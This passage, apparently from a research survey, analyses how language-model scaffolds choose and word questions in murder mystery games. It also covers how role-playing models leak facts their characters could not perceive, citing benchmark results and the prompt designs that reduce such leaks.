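On its turn to ask, a character in a murder mystery has to choose whom to question and what to ask. A poor choice of either can waste the turn, even if the other is good. A shrewd question about the ventilation duct gets no useful answer from someone who never went near it, and the best witness on the ship adds nothing new when asked about something everybody already knows.

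### ThinkThrice's prompts for asking

In ThinkThrice, after one player gives an introduction, every other player questions that player. The scaffold therefore determines whom each character addresses, and the model decides only the wording. The prompt for these questions has the same slots as the prompt for answers, including the relationship note.

In the open rounds, the model chooses whom to ask and what to ask in two separate calls. The prompt that Wu and colleagues print for choosing a person contains the names of the other players, an instruction to pick the one the character most wants to ask, and an output format. It has no slot for the character's script or for anything the players have said. If the printed prompt is complete, the model has almost no information on which to base its choice. In the example, Secretary Wen's options are Mate Zhang, Boatman Wang and Dr. Ling, and the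 model picks Dr. Ling.

The prompt for wording the question then supplies the game rules, Wen's profile with her script, and her memories about Dr. Ling. It leaves out the public background story, the current dialogue and the relationship note. Information about Wen's relationship with Dr. Ling can therefore reach the model only through her script or her memories. Wu and colleagues don't explain why they dropped the note here. The note would arguably be more useful in an open round than after an introduction, since in an open round the character has no new speech to respond to and must choose a subject itself.

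ThinkThrice's model has to pick a person in one call and then find something to ask them in the next, whereas a human player often notices a gap in the story first and then looks for somebody who can fill it. A scaffold could instead draft a question for each of the other players and keep the most promising one, though this would take a few more calls.

### Boatman Wang questions Mate Zhang

Wu and colleagues give one example of a question that follows an introduction. Mate Zhang tells the host that he is an old hand on the ship and gets on well with Boss Yang. He says he delivered some goods to Yang at 8 a.m., then patrolled the ship until he finished work at 8 p.m. Boatman Wang replies that he didn't see Zhang after finishing work at 8 p.m. He asks whether Zhang had any more contact with Yang that evening and whether Zhang knows what caused the death.

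The retrieved memories contributed nothing to this question because the search returned the host's request and Zhang's introduction, which were already in the prompt as the current dialogue. If the scaffold has just saved a speech, a search for the records most similar to it will find that speech. Excluding the latest exchange from the search would have left room for a memory Wang could compare with Zhang's account.

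The relationship note had no visible effect on Wang's question either, which any of the suspects could have asked. The note describes Wang as Zhang's partner in buying drugs, so Wang should know what kind of "goods" Zhang delivers to a bar owner with a criminal business. Wang could have asked whether the buyer was satisfied or had quarrelled with Zhang over money. In a complete game that Wu and colleagues also publish, Zhang says the deal was at 18:00, not 8 a.m., so a question about the delivery might have exposed a lie or a mistake.

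Wang also seems to have adopted a detail from Zhang, the man he was questioning. Zhang had reported finishing work at 8 p.m., but in the English translation Wang speaks of his own shift. The Chinese sentence doesn't state separately whose work ended, though the natural reading is the same. In his script, Wang is in his cabin at 7:30 p.m., about to go and see Boss Yang, so a shift ending at 8 p.m. doesn't fit. Wu and colleagues describe checks only for answers, so a false statement in a question can go straight into the other players' memories.

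Still, Wang's question is fairly good. Zhang's account stops at 8 p.m., several hours before anyone finds a body, and Wang asks about the hours in between. In the complete game, Zhang reveals that he crept into Boss Yang's cabin at 2 a.m. An honest answer to Wang would have included this.

### Secretary Wen questions Dr. Ling

Secretary Wen's question, from an open round, is much more personal. She asks Dr. Ling, "do you think Boss Yang has any suspicions about me?" She also asks whether Dr. Ling mentioned Wen's dealings with him when passing on information.

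This question clearly comes from her script, in which she plans to take over Boss Yang's business and has noticed that he boarded the ship without telling her. The retrieved memories are about other people's affairs, mainly the connection between Mate Zhang and Boatman Wang. The prompt had no relationship note, yet it produced the more personal of the two questions. One example with the note and one without can't show that the note is useless, but a long script can evidently supply a motive for a question without it.

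Wen's question is poor detective work. Her mission as a civilian is to find the murderer, and Boss Yang's opinion of her doesn't help with that. She also already believes that he suspected her. The other players probably learn more from her question than she will from the answer, because she has revealed that she had dealings she wishes Dr. Ling hadn't mentioned, and that the dead man may have had a reason to distrust her. The question suits her character, since a schemer might well be this anxious, but a careful schemer would have asked in a less revealing way.

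### Repeated questions and false premises

The complete game shows what happens when characters ask such questions one after another. Mate Zhang comes close to confessing in his introduction. He says that he sold drugs to Boss Yang, entered Yang's cabin at 2 a.m., found him dead, swapped the drugs for harmless ones and threw the deadly ones into the sea.

Secretary Wen asks Zhang why he went in, what he found and why he swapped the drugs. Zhang replies that he feared the death would expose their trade, and that he could tell from the vent that Boss Yang was dead, although he saw only Yang's feet. Boatman Wang then asks how he knew Boss Yang was dead, and Dr. Ling asks why he went in. Neither learns anything of substance that Zhang hasn't already said, and none of the three asks why the drugs he had sold were deadly.

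In the next round, Zhang asks Dr. Ling whether she had any contact with him before she went to see Boss Yang. He must know the answer. Wen had earlier asked Dr. Ling almost the same question about "Mate Zhang", and Zhang's version changes little more than the name to "me". His memory search probably returned Wen's question, and the model copied it. Dr. Ling recites her entire evening again in response.

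A question can also lead a character to make up a story. Wen accuses Boatman Wang of scheming to turn himself against Mate Zhang, which makes no sense. Wang apologises for being confusing, then describes a plan to set Boss Yang and Mate Zhang against each other, which he hadn't mentioned in his introduction. When Mate Zhang asks what the plan was for, Wang adds more details. The model seems to have been too agreeable to reject the premise, much as the characters in Smallville were too agreeable to refuse a suggestion.

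In their ablation, Wu and colleagues changed the players' memory and the treatment of their answers, then scored what the players knew and how they voted, but not the quality of their questions. They also used embeddings to measure how closely the whole conversation resembled all the players' scripts combined. The similarity rose from 0.798 with memory alone to 0.831 with the full system, but a needless question can also raise this score if it prompts a player to repeat her timeline.

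### Expected information gain

One way to define a useful question is by how much the asker can expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty. That uncertainty is the entropy H that Xu and colleagues calculated for a model's predictions, applied here to the suspects instead of the next token, with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit. In a game with five players, a civilian starts with four suspects. If all four are equally likely, H = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the answer:

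gain(q) = H − Σ P(a) H(after a)

Here P(a) is the probability of each possible answer a. Three kinds of question give quite different results:

| What the answer will do | Average uncertainty left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear two of the four suspects | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Settle whether one particular suspect did it | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Sound the same whoever is guilty | 2 bits | 0 bits |

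The question in the middle row might solve the case at once, but on average it is less informative than one that halves the list. Three times out of four, its answer clears only one person and leaves three suspects, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

"Did you kill him?" belongs in the last row, since everyone will say no. A question that somebody has already answered usually belongs there too. But a civilian who asks about something they witnessed can catch the murderer lying, since only the murderer may lie. Such a question would provide 0.81 bits if the murderer were certain to lie about it, as in the middle row, and about 0.29 bits if the murderer lied only half the time. Mate Zhang's question to Dr. Ling could have been a trap of this kind if a civilian had asked it.

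In practice, a model has to estimate how likely each suspect is to be guilty and how each would answer, and mistakes in either estimate affect the calculated gain. The calculation also assumes that the player will draw the right conclusion from what they hear.

### Why the murderer needs another measure

The murderer already knows who did it, so their uncertainty is 0 bits before and after any question. By this measure, every question they could ask has no value, but they can still change what the other players believe.

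The murderer's questions should reduce suspicion of the murderer or, better still, make it more likely that somebody else gets the most votes. Keeping the others uncertain isn't quite the same goal. Suppose a listener considers four suspects equally likely, and a well-aimed question from the murderer raises the listener's suspicion of an innocent player to 70%, leaving 10% for each of the others. The listener's entropy has fallen from 2 bits to about 1.36, so they feel better informed even though they are further from the truth. The question has helped the murderer because the listener's suspicion of them has fallen from 25% to 10%.

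Secretary Wen is in between, because she is innocent of the murder and wants to solve it but also has a plot to conceal. Her best question would gain a lot of information while revealing little, so a scaffold that scored questions only on the information they gain would keep pushing her toward ones that reveal too much.

### PLAYER*: choosing by expected information

Zhu and colleagues built the idea of information gain into a scaffold, which they first called PLAYER* and later renamed Questum. Each player keeps a list of suspects for each victim, and in every round the scaffold goes through roughly these steps:

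1. The model describes each suspect by a few attributes, called sensors, such as emotions towards the victim, motive and opportunity.
2. It compares these with an imagined murderer who has a motive, bad feelings and an opportunity. This profile can change. If the death turns out to have been an accident, for instance, the murderer no longer needs a motive.
3. It writes a question from the suspect's attributes and the relevant memories, so a suspect with a motive but no known opportunity might have to account for their movements.
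4. After the answers, it updates the attributes and removes people who no longer look suspicious.

A player is either on the list or off it, with no degrees of suspicion. With n suspects the entropy is therefore ln n, in natural units instead of bits. Cutting a list from four names to two gives a gain of ln 4 − ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is the same as 1 bit. (The paper states at one point that the aim is to maximise this entropy, but its own formula and diagram call for a shorter list, so this is presumably a slip.)

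To choose whom to ask, the scaffold combines past and expected gains:

score = β × past gain + (1 − β) × expected gain

The past gain is a weighted average over earlier rounds, in which each round counts about 37% as much as the next. For the expected gain, the model predicts whether questioning this person will yield a "high", "medium" or "low" gain, and the scaffold converts the prediction to 1, 0 or −1. Zhu and colleagues chose this over calculating the gain from probabilities because the probabilities are hard to get from closed models, and because open models tend to fix on a single suspect. The scaffold occasionally picks someone at random so that it doesn't settle on one person too early.

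PLAYER* probably chooses whom to question mostly by the model's prediction of who is worth asking, and less by who has been worth asking before. If β is 0.5, changing the prediction from "medium" to "high" adds as much to the score as having cut the suspect list by 63% in earlier rounds, which will rarely happen.

A shorter list also isn't necessarily better, because the scaffold counts the same gain whether the model removes the murderer or an innocent player.

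The murderer uses the same questioning strategy as everyone else, plus an instruction to act as if they weren't the murderer. They therefore pretend to investigate but have no measure of success of their own. Zhu and colleagues concentrated on the civilians, so their results don't show how well a model can mislead others with questions.

### What PLAYER* improved

The researchers compared PLAYER* with ThinkThrice and two other systems on their twelve games. Four annotators prepared 1,482 multiple-choice questions to test what the players knew afterwards. Of these, 117 are about objectives, such as who the murderer is or who stole a wallet. Another 800 are about the reasoning behind them, such as time, place and motive, and 565 are about relationships. The table also includes results from games the systems played with people.

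| | ThinkThrice | PLAYER* |
|---|---|---|
| Models only: civilians' win rate | 11% | 22% |
| Models only: objectives | 16.2% | 28.8% |
| Models only: reasoning | 38.4% | 42.3% |
| With people: win rate | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| With people: objectives | 29.6% | 55.6% |
| With people: reasoning | 68.4% | 72.3% |

The gains are largest for objectives. On reasoning, PLAYER* leads by only 3.9 percentage points in both settings. Better questions should have their most direct effect there, because these items cover details that a player has to get from the others. A player that keeps a list of suspects also has an advantage in identifying the murderer, whatever questions it asked. Much of the improvement may therefore come from keeping track of the case. Zhu and colleagues similarly interpret the gap as a sign that the other systems collect information but fail to use it.

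The win rates in games with people are less certain than they look. Every system's rate is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that each may come from only nine results.

The researchers also had the human players rate the relevance and depth of the questions from 1 to 5, and PLAYER* scored higher than the other systems. These ratings are better evidence of question quality than the accuracy scores, though people who have just enjoyed and won a game may rate its questions generously.

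Removing either the sensors or the shrinking suspect list made PLAYER* less accurate and more expensive. Three sensors gave a good balance of accuracy and cost. About three rounds with one question each worked nearly as well as anything longer, evidently because extra turns don't help much if the model has run out of good questions.

### Asking a person or looking for a clue

A character can also look for evidence instead of questioning anyone. *MIRAGE* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around this choice, using eight murder mysteries for two to ten characters. Each character's script has a separate part for that character's relationships. After a round of open conversation, a character can either question another player, who must respond, or investigate, which reveals a clue to everyone. The clues are pieces of the characters' scripts, so they can reveal facts that a culprit would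 deny.

Uncovering more clues didn't reliably help models identify the culprit. GPT-4o uncovered 35.92% of the clues and Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, only 18.66%. But Qwen-2-7B had the higher voting score (51.81 against 47.01), which depends on how high the real culprit ranks. The same model seems to have played every character in these games, so the results don't show whether Qwen-2-7B asked better questions or played a less convincing culprit.

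In a run of 100 rounds, Qwen-2-7B found clues quickly at first and then more slowly. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model turned from exploring to talking. But fewer clues remain as a game goes on, so the model could find them more slowly even if its preferences stayed the same.

Their most interesting result is that some models barely react to an answer. They forced culprits to reveal their guilt and measured how much four other small models, playing civilians, trusted them. A confession should remove all uncertainty, but the trust scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved by less than four points. Qwen-1.5-7B's went from 73.00 to 69.14. (The text and the table disagree about the direction for one of the models, but every change is small.) Even a perfect question would not have helped players that respond so little to the answer.

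In this test, GPT-4-turbo gives each model an interaction grade that combines reasoning, communication, observation and original thinking, but it does not score questions separately. The models' grades range only from 70.06 to 76.80.

### Training a model to ask

A 2026 project goes further in treating murderer and civilian differently. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* uses strong models to write 34 new mysteries and play through them, then trains small models on the results. The players that generate the training dialogue have separate prompts for asking:

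| | Innocent player | Murderer |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find the murderer, the method and the motive | Avoid suspicion and direct it at others |
| Questions | Uncover contradictions or new facts | Mislead, and stress other people's inconsistencies |
| Clues to share | Those that help the group reason | Real or partial clues that seem helpful but cause confusion |

Both prompts forbid inventing things like secret tunnels without evidence. Both include the character's background, the other player's introduction and the clues, but have no separate slot for the relationship, as in ThinkThrice's open rounds.

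In the sample questions, the innocent player asks what somebody was doing near the hotel at 9 p.m. and mentions having found blood there. The murderer asks, "Why did you avoid mentioning what happened after you left the bar?" This question assumes that the listener was hiding something, so it puts them on the defensive whatever the truth is. It is also good cover for the murderer, because a detective could fairly ask the same thing.

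During training, the model earns a reward for the question and another for its choice of person:

reward = γ × judge's score + (1 − γ) × choice

A player's choice of whom to question earns a reward of 1 for "the murder suspect", 0.5 for anybody else and 0 for themselves. This reward is a crude guide to who is worth asking. If "the murder suspect" means the actual murderer, a civilian earns 1 for questioning the one person allowed to lie, but only 0.5 for questioning an honest witness who could clear two suspects. Under the same reading, the murderer could never earn more than 0.5, because the only murderer they could question is themselves.

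A model judge awards up to 10 points for the question's wording. A question gets the top score if it exposes a contradiction or a weak alibi, or connects two pieces of evidence. Generic or barely related questions get 5 to 7, and those based on facts not in evidence get 1 to 4. Wen's confused accusation against Boatman Wang would presumably fall in the lowest band.

The rubric gives points for progress towards the truth. As printed, it doesn't include the player's role, although the rubrics for introductions and answers do. A murderer who creates a skilful distraction could therefore lose points for following the murderer's prompt, unless the judge mistakes the distraction for good detective work.

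After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the murderer in 36.87% of final votes, up from 25.61%. Its grade for role-play fell slightly, from 7.11 to 6.82 out of 10, while the smaller 3B model's rose from 4.69 to 6.35. These grades cover all the role-play dialogue, so a model could ask better questions after training and still lose points for a clumsy introduction.

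## Using facts in the prompt that the character did not perceive

In a murder mystery, each player's prompt leaves out the other players' scripts. In many other games and simulations, the scaffold gives the model the whole scene, and the model has to speak as a character who perceived only part of it.

In Zhang's example, a character who knows no Spanish overhears a Spanish sentence about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. When a companion asks about the conversation, the character mentions both the mirror and the warehouse, because the model can read Spanish and had the sentence in its prompt. Psychologists call the human version of this mistake the curse of knowledge, which is the difficulty people have setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less.

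### How the hidden fact gets into the prompt

The simplest design sends every character the same record of events. SOTOPIA, a test of social skills, did this for its two characters on each turn. A shared record works for two characters because each hears everything the other says. YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTOPIA-TOM* that, under the same design, a third character would receive content they should not observe. Their version builds a separate observation for each character and delivers a private message only to the recipients it names.

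Some simulations go further and have a single model write everyone's lines. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this with giving each character's model only that character's information. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B scored higher on achieving the characters' goals when one model wrote the whole conversation. In bargaining scenes, characters written this way always reached a deal, whereas separately run characters tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. A simulation can therefore look more successful than it should because its characters act on things they couldn't know.

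### Twin scenes and net use

A character who names the right hiding place may have used the hidden fact or may have guessed. To tell which, Zhang wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact, which names an object and a place. In one pair, Alex says either that the glove is in the church or that the broom is in the stairwell, and the scene state marks this as inaudible to the character, a volunteer called Mira Sen. A companion then asks Mira what information she got about the item and its location.

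A program checks each reply for the facts of both versions:

net use = I(target) − I(foil)

The target is the fact in the reply's own scene, and the foil is the fact in the twin scene. I(target) is 1 if the reply names the target's object or place and 0 otherwise, and I(foil) is defined the same way for the foil. The average of I(target) − I(foil) over many replies, in percentage points, is 0 if the hidden fact makes no difference and 100 if every reply names the target and none names the foil.

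These invented replies show how guesses cancel out:

| Mira's behaviour | Glove in the church | Broom in the stairwell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the church both times | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Says she heard nothing | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Repeats what Alex said | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

Suppose that 130 of 200 replies name their own scene's fact and 10 name the twin scene's fact. The 10 must be guesses, so about 10 of the 130 are probably lucky guesses too. Net use is 65% − 5% = 60 percentage points. The measure doesn't show which of the 130 replies were lucky guesses, so it is better for describing a model's overall behaviour than for judging a single reply.

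The program recognises 12 objects and 12 places, with their synonyms. If a reply names two places, neither counts, so a character can't score by listing possibilities. To check the program, an outside annotator labelled 150 replies and an author labelled another 640, without seeing which model or condition they came from. They agreed with the program about the target in 773 of the 782 replies with a clear label, and net use differed by at most 2.8 points in any condition. The two people labelled different samples, so the check doesn't show how often they would have disagreed.

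A model that said nothing would have a net use of 0, so Zhang also ran control scenes in which the character could perceive the fact. Permitted use is the share of replies in these scenes that use the fact, and it should be high.

### Stating the boundary and keeping it

In the first experiment, 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, played three characters from a game series in 288 scenes. Each model had up to 40 billion parameters. The hidden speech was either in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which the character doesn't speak, or in English that the character couldn't hear. The table shows average net use for five ways of stating in the prompt that the character couldn't understand or hear the speech. The whole numbers in it follow from the differences Zhang reports.

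| What the prompt states | Net use (points) |
|---|---|
| A list of the languages the character speaks | 66.7 |
| A flag marking the speech as not understood | 45 |
| The list, plus a sentence that the character doesn't speak this language | 34 |
| A flag marking the speech as not audible | 72.2 |
| The audibility flag, plus narration that the character can't hear | 46 |

The prompt's wording greatly affects how much characters leak, but no version stops the leak. Even with the explicit sentence about the language, only three models fell below 20 points, and six stayed between 39 and 69. When both boundaries are flags, characters leak unheard speech 27 points more than speech they can't understand, possibly because the model can copy an English sentence directly but has to translate a foreign one first.

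Zhang used two further tests, called probes, to find out whether the models misunderstood the scene. In the translation probe, the model had to translate the foreign sentence. Every model translated both the object and the place in at least 85% of cases for each language, so the models could understand what their characters couldn't. In the state probe, the model saw the same character sheet and scene state but didn't play the character. It only had to answer whether that character could hear and understand the speech.

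Ten of the 11 models answered the state probe correctly for 87% to 100% of the foreign-language scenes. Net use in those scenes was still 68.4 points, slightly higher than the overall average. Most models can therefore correctly say that the character did not understand and still have the character use the information. The eleventh model, GLM-4.7-Flash, always answered that the character understood. For unheard speech, Phi-4 was right in only 34% of scenes and Nemotron-3-Nano in 54%, so misreading the scene explains part of their leaks there.

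Sometimes a single reply shows both that the character couldn't perceive something and that the model used the information from the prompt anyway. One character mentions an envelope and then adds, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." In another scene, Gemma-4-31B has a character dismiss speech it couldn't hear as "drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

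The leak also depends on what the companion asks. When the speech was in a language the character didn't know, net use was 82 points if the companion asked what was said and 53 if the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. It was still 50 if the companion asked what to do next, a question that doesn't request the fact.

Several checks make it unlikely that the scoring or the choice of game produced these results. When meaningless noise replaced the speech, only 0.3% of replies named the target. With original characters in a present-day setting, net use was 50 points. When replies counted only if they named both the object and the place, net use was 48 points for speech the character did not understand and 55 for speech the character did not hear.

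### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

A second experiment added actions the character couldn't see and messages it couldn't read. Its prompts were much shorter, with a minimal scene state containing one event and a flag for whether the character could perceive it. The main results come from 96 scenes with invented characters like Mira Sen, whom no model could have learned about in training.

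The next table also compares the flag with a membership list of the characters who perceived each event, and with the flag plus a rule in prose. These changes come from 24 other scenes, so adding them to the net use column gives only a rough estimate.

| What the character missed | Net use with a flag | Change with a membership list | Change with an added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech it couldn't hear | 74.7 | +17.5 | −37.6 |
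| Speech it couldn't understand | 35.6 | +28.6 | −4.0 |
| An action it couldn't see | 60.6 | +32.9 | −17.5 |
| A message it couldn't read | 72.0 | +3.4 | −37.9 |

A membership list worked worse than a flag in every case, perhaps because the model has to detect that a name is missing from the list. The added rule helped a lot with unheard speech and private messages but hardly at all with foreign languages. Weaknesses also vary by model. For example, Mistral-Small-24B almost never used speech the character couldn't understand, but it repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies.

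Leaks also affected what characters did. In a test with four of the models, the character had to choose which of two places to search. It chose a given place 49 to 63 percentage points more often when the hidden fact named that place than when it named the other. In a stealth game, a guard whose prompt included the player's hiding place would tend to walk straight there, even if the guard never mentioned it.

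Waiting for four neutral exchanges didn't help much either. With the event still in the conversation, net use was between 51 and 71 points. For speech in an unknown language, it rose from 43 to 58.

### Larger models and proprietary models

Within two families of small open-weight models, the larger ones leaked more, possibly because a model has to understand a foreign sentence before it can leak it. Net use for speech in an unknown language rose from 13.9 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 82.7 in the 9-billion version. In Gemma-4, it rose from 12.8 points in the smallest model to 69.7 in the 12-billion version. The largest Gemma-4 model, with 31 billion parameters, leaked less than the 12-billion version, at 45.7 points, and a flag for comprehension reduced that to 3.1.

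Model size alone doesn't prevent these leaks, however. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked speech the character hadn't understood at 71.2 points and speech the character hadn't heard at 78.3.

Five of the six proprietary models, which are available only as a service, rarely leaked. Zhang tested them with the question about what was said, one of those that had made the open-weight models leak most. The table shows the lowest and highest net use across four ways of stating the boundary.

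| Model | Net use (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2 to 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 to 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.0 to 35.8 |

All six models used permitted facts in at least 99% of control replies, so those that avoided facts the character hadn't perceived weren't simply withholding everything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more with a direct flag for comprehension (35.8) than with only a list of languages (26.0), whereas the open-weight models on average leaked more with the list. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, Sonnet's net use of unperceived facts with the list fell to 3.0, while its use of permitted facts stayed at 100%.

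### The same boundary in another format

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first experiment but at none in the second, which used shorter prompts with the same boundary. To find out why, Zhang took the shorter prompts and swapped in one part at a time from the first experiment: the system prompt (the general instructions to the model), the character sheet, the layout of the scene state or the companion's question.

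For Gemma-4-31B, the layout alone raised net use from 0 to 62 points. The layout hardly mattered to Qwen3.8-27B, but a different character sheet raised its net use from 9 to 68. A repeat with 96 new scenes gave much the same pattern:

| Model | Short prompt | New layout | New character sheet | New question | All four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 96 | 0 | 8 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 12 | 72 | 0 | 71 |
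| Falcon-H1-34B | 25 | 98 | 78 | 98 | 100 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 57 | 73 | 74 | 98 | 90 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81 | 90 | 79 | 100 | 100 |

The system prompt alone changed little for these models. But in a separate test, a system prompt that told the model to respect the scene's knowledge boundaries roughly halved net use for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, while Qwen3.5-9B stayed at about 84 points.

The changes affected the proprietary models less. Changing all four parts raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four stayed at or below 1. Changing only the layout or only the character sheet had no effect on Gemini, so testing each change separately could have missed the problem.

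A model that doesn't leak secrets in one version of a game may therefore leak them after someone reformats the scene state. Differences in format also make it hard to compare kinds of leak across experiments, so the second experiment stated all four boundaries in the same way.

### Writing as an author, and thinking first

These leaks may come from training on fiction rather than from role-play. Narrators often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things the characters failed to notice. A model trained on many such stories may therefore continue the scene like a narrator who knows everything.

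In a third experiment, Zhang kept the scenes and the question about what was said, but told the model either to write the character's line as the author of the scene or to describe the scene as a narrator.

| Model writes as | Speech not understood | Speech not heard | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 82 | 87 | 88% |
| The scene's author | 76 | 81 | 84% |
| A narrator | 95 | 97 | 98% |

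A narrator is free to state the hidden fact, so the last row only confirms that the models could find it. The first two rows are close, which fits the idea that the model writes like an author in both cases. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured what the models wrote, not their internal processing. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but also lowered permitted use by 9 points.

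Letting open-weight models reason before they replied helped very little overall. Average net use hardly changed for speech the character didn't understand. For speech the character didn't hear, it fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with foreign speech, where its net use rose from 63 to 89. Its reasoning sometimes included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, and the reply then revealed where the wallet was.

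### Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Researchers had found a similar weakness in language models by asking them questions about characters in a story. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and then Anne moves the marble to a basket. A child passes by saying that Sally will look for it in the box.

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) builds a test from 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get coffee, and while she is away the others discuss Linda's golden retriever. The model receives the whole conversation and must say what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The correct answer is that she doesn't know. The model must also answer questions about who knows the breed, and if it tracks Kailey's knowledge, it should get the whole set right. People did so for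 87.5% of the sets, and the best GPT-4 result at the time was 26.6%. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints later scores for slightly newer models, including 11.1% for GPT-4o and 44.4% for the reasoning model o1-preview.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is the closest parallel to the state probe. In one of its 1,147 stories, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and carries it to the till, and the chips inside are mouldy. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether this was reasonable. In the updated results, GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 64.4% of the questions about behaviour and 40.0% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would give 50%, so on the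 last kind of question GPT-5 must often have judged Mary as if she knew about the mould.

Gu and colleagues also reminded models of their own answer about the character's awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score for judging behaviour rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. Llama-3.1-405B reached only 25.8% on judging behaviour with the reminder. As in role-play, stating the limits of what a character knows helps some models much more than others.

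These tests differ from Zhang's in two ways. The model has to infer that Mary can't see into the can, whereas the scene state specifies that Mira couldn't hear Alex. If Mira uses what Alex said, that is therefore harder to explain as a failure of inference. The role-playing model also writes freely instead of choosing an answer, which is closer to how people use such characters.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning helps with theory of mind. De Haan and colleagues found that current reasoning models were nearly perfect on the classic tests and handled altered stories better. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally did no better than comparable models without reasoning, and that more reasoning effort sometimes lowered their scores. The mixed results for role-play are compatible with both findings, since more reasoning nearly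 stopped Claude Sonnet 5.5 from using facts its character had not perceived but made GLM-4.7-Flash worse.

Models can also make the opposite mistake, which in role-play would mean having a character overlook something in plain sight. In one altered story from de Haan and colleagues, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. Adu can see the flower when he comes back, but every model tested predicted that he would look on the chest.

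### Having the model filter the scene

If the model has trouble ignoring a fact the character did not perceive, it could remove that fact before answering. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests this with two prompts. In the first, the model gets the story and lists the events a character knows about. In the second, it gets only those events and the question to answer.

On false-belief questions from the ToMi test, GPT-3.5 improved from 67% to 81%. When a single prompt asked for both steps, its score fell to 59%, and it often answered according to the true state of the world. When people wrote the filtered stories, it scored 96%, so most of the mistakes it made at 81% came from poor filtering.

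Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, compared labelling the text a character had not perceived with removing it. On FANToM conversations, models identified who had perceived each remark with an average accuracy of about 93%. But when the prompt included correct labels showing who had perceived each remark, GPT-4o answered every question correctly in only 0.6% of the sets of false-belief questions. When the researchers used the same labels to remove the remarks the character had missed, that figure rose to 57.1%. Most other models gained less, and Mixtral 8x22B got slightly worse.

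Zhang applied the idea to role-play with a list-first prompt. The model first writes down the things its character is currently able to see, hear and follow, and it bases its answer on that list. This cut net use by 64.7% on average. The model's use of speech that came through a working translator, which was permitted, fell by only 2 points.

The method works only if the list leaves out the hidden fact. Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B left it out and leaked almost nothing afterwards. But GLM-4.7-Flash included hidden facts in 91% of its lists for speech the character couldn't understand, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases. A scaffold that uses this method should check the list before the model writes the reply.

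### A view containing only what the character observes

A scaffold that already has a record of what each character can perceive can filter the prompt itself instead of relying on the model to do it. It can include the events the character perceived and, for each of the others, only the part that was observable. If Mira can't see what Alex is hiding, her prompt contains "Alex appears to put something away." If Alex sends a private message or speaks in a language Mira doesn't know, her prompt includes the fact that Alex sent a message or spoke in that language, but not the content. If Mira heard nothing, her prompt omits the event.

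The table compares this view with other methods for six open-weight models and 48 scenes. Each cell gives net use in points, followed by permitted use in per cent.

| Method | Not heard | Not understood | Not seen | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene with a flag | 57 / 90 | 31 / 92 | 46 / 79 | 57 / 94 |
| Flag and a prose rule | 34 / 93 | 32 / 96 | 27 / 97 | 31 / 97 |
| Model filters the scene | 48 / 94 | 2 / 63 | 22 / 82 | 5 / 53 |
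| Hidden event removed | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |
| Observed-only view | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |

Filtering by the model stopped most leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also sharply reduced permitted use. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese, so its permitted use in those scenes fell from 86% to 0%. With the prose rule, permitted use rose, but about 30 points of net use remained in every column.

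The observed-only view stopped the leaks with little or no loss. In the larger test with all 11 open-weight models, it lowered average net use from 60.7 points to zero and raised permitted use by 0.6 points. The small losses the table shows for some kinds of event probably come from the changed layout, since the view keeps everything the character is allowed to use. Hidden facts also stopped influencing where characters searched.

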